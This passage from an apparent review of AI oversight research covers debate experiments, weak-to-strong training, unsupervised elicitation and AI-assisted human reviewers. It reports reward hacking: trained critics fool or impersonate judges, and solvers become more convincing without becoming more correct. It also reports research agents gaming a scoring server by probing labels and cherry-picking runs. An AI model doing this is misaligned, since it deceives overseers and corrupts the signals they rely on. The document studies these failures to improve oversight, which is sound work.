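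Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them well, so there was little left to improve. They think this led the other team to weaken the model by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens. DeepMind's own problems were hard enough that both the solver and the critic still had room to improve. The MATH results give this explanation some support. When the researchers also used the Qwen model as the judge, it was almost perfect at the start of training, and every method, including training on the answer key, produced similar results.

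Saturation could also encourage bad critics, because when nearly every solution is right, a critic can win mostly by inventing errors. But saturation can't be the whole explanation, since Bob hacked the judge on DeepMind's unsaturated problems until the researchers limited how much he could write. The MATH team blames the rules of the game, in which the critic earns reward only for rejections and has the last word, but DeepMind's main game has both of those features. The word limit is therefore an obvious possible explanation for the different results, as is the weaker judge. Neither team reports trying the MATH game with a 150-word limit, although a run would cost only about $250.

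An easy task can also hide reward hacking by the solver. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics with their reasoning suppressed, rewarding them only when a judge model accepted their answers. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. At that accuracy, the gap between the two rates could be at most 80 points, and it reached 74. If the models had been right 95% of the time, the gap could have been at most 5 points, and the judge would have looked reliable. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all the judges had to agree to accept an answer.

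### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, studies judges' verdicts rather than training. The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge from the same model family. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. The critic could agree with the solver if it thought the answer was right. The baseline was open consultancy.

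The judges' score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. Like the correlation coefficient in the DeepMind study, macro-F1 is low for a judge that accepts every answer (0.378 when 60.8% of the answers are right).

In the table, the critic's lead is its macro-F1 minus the macro-F1 of a judge that sees only the answer. The lead is in points, calculated from the published error counts. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

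| Debater and judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Critic's lead | Judge checks, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | +19 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.766 | 0.906 | +18 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.615 | 0.773 | +12 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | −6 | 82% → 31% |
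| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | +1 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The researchers conclude that it helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings.

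One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching diagram, with *n* points. The sizes of its branches had to add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the solver's program ruled out only totals below *n*. Working alone, the judge ran the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic explained the true minimum, the judge tried a new case with three points and a total of 3. The program built a tree with a total of 5, and the judge rejected the program.

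A gpt-oss judge did much worse with a similar warning. The program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right output was 1. The critic identified this input as a problem but misreported what the program printed. The judge responded with a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special case that didn't exist in the code, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The two-part condition fits the data, but five pairings are too few to establish it. Both parts held in the first three pairings and both failed in the last two, so we can't tell which part matters. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. The researchers describe the condition as a hypothesis.

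The size of the benefit also depended on the judge model and its instructions. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model raised the consultancy score to 0.805 and hardly changed the debate score, so debate's lead fell from 14 points to 3. Keeping the smaller judge but simplifying its instructions cut the lead to 7 points, again by raising the consultancy score. The original instructions to distrust the solver had made the judge worse at consultancy. With both changes, the remaining lead of 2 points was not statistically significant.

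*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added competition mathematics and counted five successes in eight pairings, but this count depends on the baseline. In consultancy, the solver's speeches in its own defence can mislead the judge. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but a judge who saw only the answer scored 0.750, so debate beat consultancy only by avoiding the harm done by the speeches. Debate was clearly better than showing the judge the answer alone in four of the eight pairings.

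The update also casts doubt on how much the judges check. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge labelled 87.5% of cases correctly when the critic was right, but only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspect that it mostly accepted the critic's view without checking. The high checking rates in the table don't rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts and a language model did the classifying. However, critics probably make more mistakes on harder questions, which would lower the judge's score on those cases even if it were checking.

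A commenter on the post objected that the method is an elaborate grader and not a test of debate, because a critic who is free to agree isn't an opponent. The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version isn't adversarial. On macro-F1, they replied that plain accuracy had risen too, by about 11 points for the Gemini and Opus pairings and 8 for the larger Qwen pairing on code.

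The team's first results, which Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026, were less encouraging. In nearly every condition, judges did as well or better when they saw the answers without the arguments. On one set of programming tasks, debate raised the share of failing programs that the judge accepted from 30% to 90%. The researchers traced this to faulty tasks. One task required a series covering an inclusive range of dates, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten days, but its test required nine. A program that followed the instructions failed the test, and a judge who accepted it was marked wrong. Bad tests were not the only cause, however, because arguments also did harm on a version of the tasks that the researchers had begun to clean up.

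### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

A training run can fail because of poor settings even if the protocol is sound. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, avoided this problem by imitating training with many samples. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That came to about 52,500 replies and cost roughly $500 per question. A weaker Qwen model then read the exchange and estimated how likely each solution was to be correct.

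A solver that has learned to please the judge will produce more of the solutions that the judge likes. The researchers simulate this by drawing *n* solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one with the highest score. If there are *N* solutions, ranked from 1 for the lowest score to *N* for the highest, the chance of keeping the solution with rank *r* is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With ten draws from a pool of 50 solutions, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. The same calculation applies to a critic, who keeps the critique that most damages the solver. The researchers can therefore strengthen either player without generating new solutions or critiques.

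The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean). With no critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems, where the solver was exploiting the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic reduced this exploitation on the programming and Lean questions. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles but reduced it on Lean, where letting the solver think for longer also worked better than debate.

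Strengthening the critic made almost no difference to the solver's accuracy. In a follow-up, extra critiques helped mainly by making each solution's average score steadier. Selecting the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. A stronger critic did help on some individual programming questions, usually because it could work out a case in which the program failed.

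One of the group's own examples shows how unreliable such a critique can be. A marker starts at the middle of three points in a line and moves to a neighbouring point at random, and the program has to calculate the average number of moves needed to visit both ends. The right answer is 5, because the first move reaches one end and reaching the other takes four more on average, but the program's formula gives 6. After a weak critique that also arrived at 6, the judge gave the solver a 59% chance of being right. The strongest critic calculated 4 and rejected the formula on that basis, and the judge then lowered the solver's chance to zero. This verdict was correct even though the critic's arithmetic was also wrong, an error the judge had little chance of noticing because it had to answer with a single word.

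The critics also could not reason privately before writing. They often reported several nonexistent flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

### Agreements and conflicts

The table sets the four studies side by side.

| | Kenton and colleagues | MATH training experiment | Elasky and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the players improve | Training | Training | They don't | Selection among samples |
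| Must the critic attack? | Its reward favours attack | Its reward favours attack | No | Yes |
| Does a critic help? | Yes, by 2.1 points at the peak | Yes, with the weaker judge | In some pairings | Generally yes |
| Does a stronger or trained critic help? | Yes, fixed critics did no better than the baseline | The trained critic hacked the judge | Not tested | Little or no effect |
| Does a rebuttal help? | Only with a weakened judge | Not tested separately | No | On two tasks, but it hurts on Lean |
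| Does the judge stay reliable? | Yes, with word limits | No | Not tested under training | A critic reduces hacking on two tasks |

The most consistent finding is that one independent critique is useful. It reduces the number of wrong answers the judge accepts, which matters in training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the mistake. Rebuttals help much less consistently. In the pairings where Elasky and colleagues found a benefit, the judge gave the same verdict with or without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

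The results conflict more seriously on whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than having no critic at all, and they conclude that the critic (Bob) has to learn alongside the model it critiques (Alice). Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic did about as well as an optimised one. The results probably differ because a full training run puts much more pressure on the critic than choosing the best of ten samples. Training also produces tricks that work on every question, such as impersonating the judge, while Arcadia's method selects solutions for each question separately. Arcadia acknowledges both limits and doesn't treat its result as conclusive.

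DeepMind's data suggest that such general tricks are easy to learn. When training used only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on the answer key did noticeably worse on new problems, but skill at convincing the judge carried over more easily, possibly because the judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while each kind of mathematical problem needs its own knowledge.

### Marking only the final answer

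In DeepMind's experiment, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, regardless of her reasoning. Kenton and colleagues point out that this can be harder than finding a flaw in her argument. Suppose Alice simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s and gets 1/4. Bob rightly objects that this isn't a valid method, but 1/4 is correct, so the judge should side with Alice. If she simplifies 12/24 by crossing out the two 2s, she also gets 1/4, which is wrong, so Bob should win. Bob's objection is equally sound in both cases, so the judge can't rely on it and has to work out the fraction for itself.

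This removes much of debate's supposed advantage, since the theory assumes that settling one disputed step is easier than solving the whole problem. Debate may therefore work better than results on final answers suggest if judges can reject bad reasoning directly.

In a related experiment, the researchers used the answer key to train Bob in two ways. He became reasonably good at classifying Alice's solutions when they rewarded him for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Knowing that a solution is wrong is evidently not enough to convince a weak judge, which may be noisy or slow to revise its verdict. This resembles the second part of Elasky and colleagues' condition, that the judge must be able to use what the critic knows.

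*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* left out mathematics for a similar reason. In one trial debate, the critic approved a correct answer without checking the step the whole argument depended on. In another, it checked the arithmetic behind a wrong answer but missed that the question had been misread. Scoring against an answer key would reward the critic in the first case and penalize it in the second, though its checking was careless in both. The researchers suggested grading the reasoning against a rubric instead, but when they added mathematics in June, they still scored final answers.

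### What the teams expect on fuzzy tasks

None of the teams claims that its results carry over to fuzzy tasks. Kenton and colleagues call whether they do the most critical open question. They worry that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a flattering or merely plausible one. As a next step, they suggest training smaller models on fuzzy tasks and using a more powerful model, kept out of training, in place of the answer key. This would reveal only those errors that the stronger model doesn't share. Shared errors are a real concern, because the wrong answers in Zhou's experiment fooled judges from several model families and of several sizes.

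Elasky and colleagues think a critic could point out a hidden assumption in a research proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment, but they haven't tested this. An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* explains that they began with code and logic because they couldn't have told whether the judge's verdicts on research proposals were right. They recommend checking that the critic is a better classifier than the judge before relying on debate, but this check also needs an answer key. For a fuzzy task, a developer would have to run the check on similar questions with known answers and hope that the critic's advantage carried over.

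Arcadia Alignment fears that on hard-to-verify questions, models will become more persuasive faster than they become more accurate. It regards checkable tasks as a minimum test, and plans to use its sampling method on harder-to-verify tasks and on protocols that split a problem into simpler claims. Another uncertainty is that all the judges in the four studies were models, and Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people more reliably than it helped weaker models.

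The MATH team wants to use debate for research tasks such as designing experiments and interpreting results. It now thinks that developers may prefer their most capable model as the judge, and that studies should cover strong judges as well as weak ones. A stronger judge should be harder to fool, but a critic also helps it less. On the programming problems, debate added only 2 or 3 points once the Qwen judge was as large as the debaters.

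## Weak-to-strong training and clean datasets

Debate is meant to improve the judge's verdicts before a model learns from them, whereas weak-to-strong training uses the weak supervisor's labels as they are. Researchers can test weak-to-strong training on almost any task that has an answer key. Results vary widely across tasks, and recent studies suggest that the good results depend partly on unusually clean datasets.

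### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, reports the same experiment on three kinds of task. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the smallest was pretrained with about a ten-millionth of the compute used for the largest.

The language tasks came from 22 existing datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the researchers converted into choices between two labels. In the chess puzzles, the model was given a position and had to name the best move. The last task was reward modelling, the step in RLHF where a model learns to predict which of several replies people prefer. It used data from the training of ChatGPT. Reward modelling is the fuzziest of the three because its answer key consists of human preferences. If most raters favour long replies, a model that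 shares this bias is scored as correct.

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Near 0% with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student are close in size | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |
| Effect of a larger student | Recovery rises | Recovery falls | Little change |
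| Effect of adding intermediate models | Small gain | Large gain | No gain |
| Most effective fix | Rewarding confidence | Intermediate models | Extra training on conversations |

Students beat their teachers in almost every case, which Burns and colleagues note there was no obvious reason to expect. But the results don't consistently track how fuzzy the tasks are. Chess is the least fuzzy of the three kinds of task, yet when the gap between teacher and student was wide, students did better on the language tasks, which include moral judgements, than on chess. Reward modelling did badly even when teacher and student were close in size, but it differs from the other tasks in too many ways to attribute this to fuzziness alone. The researchers list the difference in results as an open question.

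Each fix suited one kind of task. On the language tasks, the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answer. If the teacher labels a lease "no penalty" but the student leans strongly towards "penalty", the added term counteracts the push towards the teacher's label. When the smallest teacher trained the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training.

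In chess, the smallest model taught a somewhat larger one, which taught a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. This helped because students recovered much more of the performance gap when they were only somewhat larger than their teachers. On the other tasks, a large difference in size hadn't reduced recovery, so there was little for intermediate models to improve.

For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to continue conversations from the same data, without telling it which replies people had preferred. This raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points. However, some of those replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the student may have picked up information that a weak teacher couldn't have supplied. Recovery reached 30% to 40% when the researchers also stopped training at the best point, but they needed the correct answers to find it.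 When the gap between teacher and student was wide, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes, sometimes well before it had seen all the training data once.

The confidence fix didn't reliably help even in other language experiments. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student with 14 billion. Adding the confidence term lowered recovery on two of their four datasets, raised it on one and made no difference on the other. They suspect their models were too close in size for the term to help.

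Their own method combined weak-to-strong training with debate. Copies of the strong model debated each question, and an ensemble of four weak teachers trained on the true answers with the debates in their input. The teachers then labelled new examples for the student. On science questions, recovery rose from 44% to 76.5%, but accuracy rose only from 91.5% to 92.6%.

Lang and colleagues also report a recovery of 70% on a set of human preferences, although reward modelling had gone badly at OpenAI. However, the weak teacher and the model trained on the true labels had both learned almost nothing about the task. The teacher scored 48.8%, the student 50.2%, and the model trained on the true labels 50.8%, while guessing between two equally common labels would score 50%. The student therefore closed (50.2 − 48.8) ÷ (50.8 − 48.8), or 70%, of a gap of two percentage points.

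### How people's errors differ from a small model's

Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem of people supervising a more capable AI.

One concerns the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. A student that learns to predict its teacher's labels perfectly, including the errors, recovers none of the gap. Large language models seem to have trouble predicting a small model's errors. In the experiments, larger students agreed with their teacher's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though all had trained on those mistakes. People's errors should be much easier to learn, because a model's training data is full of them. A model trained on thousands of tenants' complaints may be able to predict exactly which clauses tenants overlook. If it then trains on labels from a tenant who overlooks the same clauses, "what a tenant would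 say" fits the labels better than "what the lease provides".

The other concerns what the student already knows. The models trained on text written by people, which almost certainly includes science questions much like the ones in the language tasks. The student had therefore seen good answers before the weak teacher labelled anything. A future model's knowledge of things that no person understands would not come from such examples, and might be harder to bring out.

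The researchers tested this second concern on a small scale with images. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to teach a model that had learned from pictures without ever seeing a category label. The student still did much better than AlexNet. This is encouraging, but the categories were easy for people to recognise. To test the concern about errors, the researchers suggest having schoolchildren of about eight teach the strongest models and checking whether the results look similar.

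Both differences would make the published recovery figures too optimistic. The reward-modelling figures have a further limit: Burns and colleagues measured how well the student predicted preferences, but didn't use those predictions to train an assistant, as developers would. Their results therefore don't show whether a reward model trained on weak labels would remain reliable when an assistant's training could exploit its mistakes.

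### Agents that search for training methods

Weak-to-strong training is unusually convenient to research because a computer can score each attempt. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore gave the research to AI agents. They provided nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with a weak teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion, and told them to maximise the performance gap recovered. The student's main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The agents could propose methods, run experiments and read each other's findings, but they couldn't see the true labels. Instead, they sent predictions to a remote program that returned a score.

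Two human researchers spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five more days. Their work took 800 hours in total across the nine copies and cost about $18,000.

The 97% may be inflated, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and so could tune their methods to the test. Some changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. Others trained from many random starting points and kept whichever run happened to score best. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that the company detected and disqualified entries that had gamed the set-up.

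Applying the methods to other tasks is a better test. The researchers tested two of the best ones on mathematics and coding, where the student had to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods.

| Method | Gap recovered, mathematics | Gap recovered, code |
|---|---|---|
| Best on chat preferences | 94% | 47% |
| Second best | 75% | Worse than no improvement |

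The best method's 47% on code was still about double the human researchers' result. The second method relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before any training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's own data on which replies people found helpful. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from which reply the strong model prefers, and trains the student on corrected labels. The score rose by half a point, which could be due to chance. On this data, the strong model's preferences were too slight to correct much. The researchers had the model answer only "A" or "B" without reasoning first, and they think a better way of asking for its preferences might have helped.

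The two accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical post describes one that had recovered 78% of the gap on chat preferences, not 97%. So it isn't clear that anyone has tried the best method on a large model.

We can learn as much about testbeds from the agents' shortcuts as from their scores. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common candidate answer was usually right, so the student could ignore the teacher and pick that answer. On the coding problems, agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be correct, or ran the programs. The researchers had tried to remove such patterns from the data but had not predicted any of these tricks.

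To test generalisation, they had also set aside harder problems, including questions from a national mathematics competition. Methods built on the shortcuts passed that test too, because the harder problems contained the same patterns. A test set can differ from the training data in difficulty and source and still fail to reveal the flaw. For this reason, the researchers ran the search on chat preferences, where they thought such shortcuts were harder to find, and recommend trying methods on entirely new datasets.

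### Easy examples, or no labels at all

If wrong labels are the problem, a supervisor could label only the cases she is sure about. The tenant might label only two-page leases, which she understands completely, and hope that the model applies the same standard to forty-page ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) found that it often worked surprisingly well. Models trained on easy questions sometimes did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. The paper also argued that easy data could even be better, because labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes.

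Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They judged difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question, using a formula from educational testing. If θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty, the model answers correctly with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − β))),

so a model has an even chance on a question that matches its ability. The researchers divided six datasets into ten levels each, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the levels grew further apart, and sometimes the trained model did worse than it had before training.

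These difficulty scores had little to do with what people find hard. In one set of mathematics problems, the number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models. In another, the correlation was slightly negative. This might explain part of the disagreement, since six of the seven measures that Hase and colleagues used were of difficulty for people. Questions that people find easy probably include many that models find hard, so an "easy" training set chosen by people may cover more levels of difficulty for models than it seems to. That would help oversight, where people can label only what they find easy. Kordi and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

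Hard questions may also differ from easy ones in form. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that models trained on small graph problems usually improved on larger ones, but that transfer was harder when the same kind of problem appeared in a different form. A developer who moves from marked exam questions to research proposals changes both the form and the difficulty of the task.

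Unsupervised elicitation gives up on outside labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for the set of labels that makes most sense to the model itself. It gives each possible set of labels D a score:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose the model has to label two pairs of opposite claims about which action is more harmless. One pair compares lying with honesty, and the other compares cheating on a software test with writing correct code. Marking both claims in a pair true would be a contradiction. Marking honesty and cheating as more harmless would avoid contradictions, but the labels wouldn't fit any concept the model has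 learned. Marking honesty and correct code as more harmless fits a single concept, so each label helps the model predict the others. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, usually keeping changes that raise the score.

ICM nearly matched training on the true labels for grade-school math (77.0% against 78.1%) and common misconceptions (90.9% against 92.0%). For preferences between chatbot replies, it beat training on labels from individual people (68.0% against 65.5%). People are poor at guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. They were right 60% of the time, while the model was right about 80% of the time with ICM.

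The researchers also made ICM fail on purpose. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the model's concept of a good poem suggested this rule, and ICM did no better than chance. The method can only elicit a concept that is already prominent in the model.

Finally, they used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and compared that assistant with one trained on Anthropic's human labels. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored both. Their average scores were similar, but the assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. These results don't establish that the method suits fuzzy tasks better than crisp ones, because they measure only how highly that reward model rated each assistant, and chat and safety had no answer key to check its ratings against.

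Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, looked for simpler explanations of ICM's success. They put a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt, and this alone recovered between 53% and 93% of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correct ones. Random labels can't teach the model which answers are right, but they show it the kind of question and the form of the answer, which was most of what it needed on these datasets.

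A simple method did almost as well as correct labels, recovering 83% to 100% of the same gap. It fed the model's own answers back as examples for the next round, which is called bootstrapping, and forced the answers to be consistent. The researchers had trouble reproducing ICM itself. On the chatbot preferences, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%, and only someone with an answer key would have known to stop at 75%.

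Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the misconceptions data leaked answers. The consistency rule required answers with the same true label to receive the same predicted label, so a confident prediction for one answer could determine the rest. When they used about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, models trained on true labels improved by roughly ten percentage points, while the unsupervised ones mostly didn't improve. They conclude that matching the performance of models trained on true labels is not a demanding test on such datasets.

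### The professor's answer

Some of the same researchers then built harder tests. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual datasets lack three features of real tasks. Real data may have some trait that is more salient to the model than truth. It may contain far more right answers than wrong ones, or the reverse. And it may include questions that have no definite answer, or one the model could not determine.

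Their first test adds a distraction to grade-school math problems. A problem might ask how many rolls a baker has left after making 48 and selling a quarter of them. One response gives the correct answer, 36, and the other gives 12, the number sold. The model has to label as true or false the claim that the first response is more correct than the second. The researchers add a sentence to the prompt saying that the writer is unsure but that a professor said the answer is 12. Across the dataset, the professor backs one response of each pair at random, so he is right half the time.

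Suppose there are 1,000 such problems. Labeling by arithmetic could get nearly all of them right, while labeling by the professor's opinion would get about 500. But both sets of labels are consistent, because each picks exactly one response per problem, and both are easy to predict from a few examples, because each follows a single rule. An unsupervised method selects labels that are consistent and predictable, so it favors arithmetic only if arithmetic is the more salient rule to the model.

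Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it takes much less compute. They also tried several kinds of probe, which are small classifiers that score a claim's truth from the model's internal activity. One kind looks for a pattern in which "this claim is true" and "this claim is false" get confident, opposite scores. An easy-to-hard version was trained on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included the professor.

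Other cues reduced accuracy less. When the researchers added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one response, most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy. When they put one response in the past or future tense, most stayed within two. They think a professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible, but they inferred it from these same results and had no separate measure of salience.

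The professor also illustrates Burns and colleagues' worry about human errors. A small model's mistakes are hard to imitate, but a model can easily pick up a respected person's beliefs from the text and mistake them for the truth.

The table shows the methods' results across all the tests. AUROC is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen good example higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

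| Feature added | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noticeable trait | Mathematics, with a professor's opinion | Most methods lost more than 10 points |
| Noticeable trait | Mathematics, with extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Noticeable trait | Mathematics, with a changed tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Noticeable trait | Political statements, to judge for accuracy | All but one type of method followed political leaning more than accuracy |
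| Noticeable trait | News comments, to judge for sexual explicitness | All but bootstrapping followed toxicity about as much, or more |
| Unbalanced labels | Mathematics, correct solutions only | Two unsupervised probes did much worse |
| Unbalanced labels | Mathematics, wrong solutions only | The same two probes did as well or better |
| Unbalanced labels | Computer commands, 99% or 100% safe | AUROC of 0.75 at most, except for the easy-to-hard probe |
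| No definite answer | Mathematics mixed with political opinions | All methods were overconfident about the opinions |

The political statements and news comments are more natural than the professor example, because nobody had to insert the distracting trait. The prompts clearly asked for the intended quality. The methods found political leaning when asked for it, but most of them still found political leaning when asked for factual accuracy.

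The researchers unbalanced the labels by changing the proportion of correct solutions or safe commands in the training data. The commands came from an AI agent that was either doing a routine computing task or secretly downloading and running dummy malware. This test resembles a real use, because a company monitoring its agents would have plenty of safe examples and few or no attacks. The results for mathematics were harder to predict. The probes first subtract the average activity across all examples, which should remove information about truth whenever every example is correct or every example is wrong. The subtraction hurt the probes when every example was correct but not when every example was wrong, which surprised the researchers.

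To include questions with no answer, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with opinions, such as whether the law should treat gun ownership as a fundamental right. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, wrong solutions very low scores, and opinions scores in between. So the researchers measured what share of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. If both kinds of item had the same average score, the share would be 50% if their scores varied equally and 90% if the mathematics scores varied nine times as much. Every method scored below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well.

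Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain some of these failures in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work. Bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some of the probes learned to distinguish mathematics from politics instead of true from false.

### Partial remedies

The researchers hoped that combining methods would help, but no combination did well on all the tests. One approach had many probes vote, in case at least some tracked truth rather than a distraction. A version of this resisted political leaning in the political statements, where every other method failed, but it didn't resist toxicity in the news comments. The other approach trained a probe on both unlabelled examples of the real task and labelled examples of an easy one, so that the easy labels would rule out the wrong concepts.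 Combinations of this second kind sometimes did better than either method alone.

The easy-to-hard probe had one clear success. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 at spotting malicious commands after learning only from comparisons of numbers. It never used the unbalanced training data, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it reached 0.67, while another method reached 0.75 with the same model when the data were balanced. A developer choosing between the two methods would need to know how balanced the data were, which is hard to determine without labels.

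Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training or any other method that retrains the whole model, so their results don't show whether the 2023 fixes or the agents' methods would do better. Their models also had to answer without working through the problem first. If a model did the sum about the rolls before answering, the professor might influence its answer less, although that wouldn't help with a question it couldn't work out. The mixture of mathematics and politics is also artificial, and the researchers note that this made it easier for some methods to separate the two subjects.

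They warn against treating success on their datasets as proof that a method is safe, because a method that passed every test might still fail on a real task for a reason nobody has thought of. Their example is a developer who uses unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. Nobody would have labels to test the detector on, so its failures could go unnoticed until one caused serious harm.

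## Human reviewers helped by AI: quiz questions, planted errors and natural errors

Weak-to-strong experiments use a small model as the supervisor, and most recent debate experiments use models as judges. Other researchers have kept people as the reviewers and given them an AI to help. The best-known result of this kind comes from a 2022 Anthropic experiment that tested the company's version of sandwiching.

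### A chatbot that was often wrong

Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. One group worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions at school, university and professional level. The other worked on the QuALITY story questions, and could read the story but had only five minutes per question. Everyone answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then 100 without it.

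| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (MMLU) or readers with no time limit (QuALITY), estimated | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who could question the chatbot however they liked beat its own best score by about ten percentage points on both tasks. On MMLU, they learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. They also asked it whether each answer, taken separately, was true or false, and restarted the conversation to see whether the chatbot would contradict itself.

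Unlike in real supervision, participants saw the correct answer after each question, which made the task easier because they could learn which strategies worked. The sample was only four people per task, because the researchers dropped one of the five in each group for scoring far above the chatbot without help. Sandwiching needs people who can't do the task alone, but the researchers acknowledge that dropping the best performers makes it harder to notice cases where the chatbot doesn't help. The group was also overconfident. When its combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

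### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts to find out where the gains came from. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that people may have followed a simple rule of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the chatbot's.

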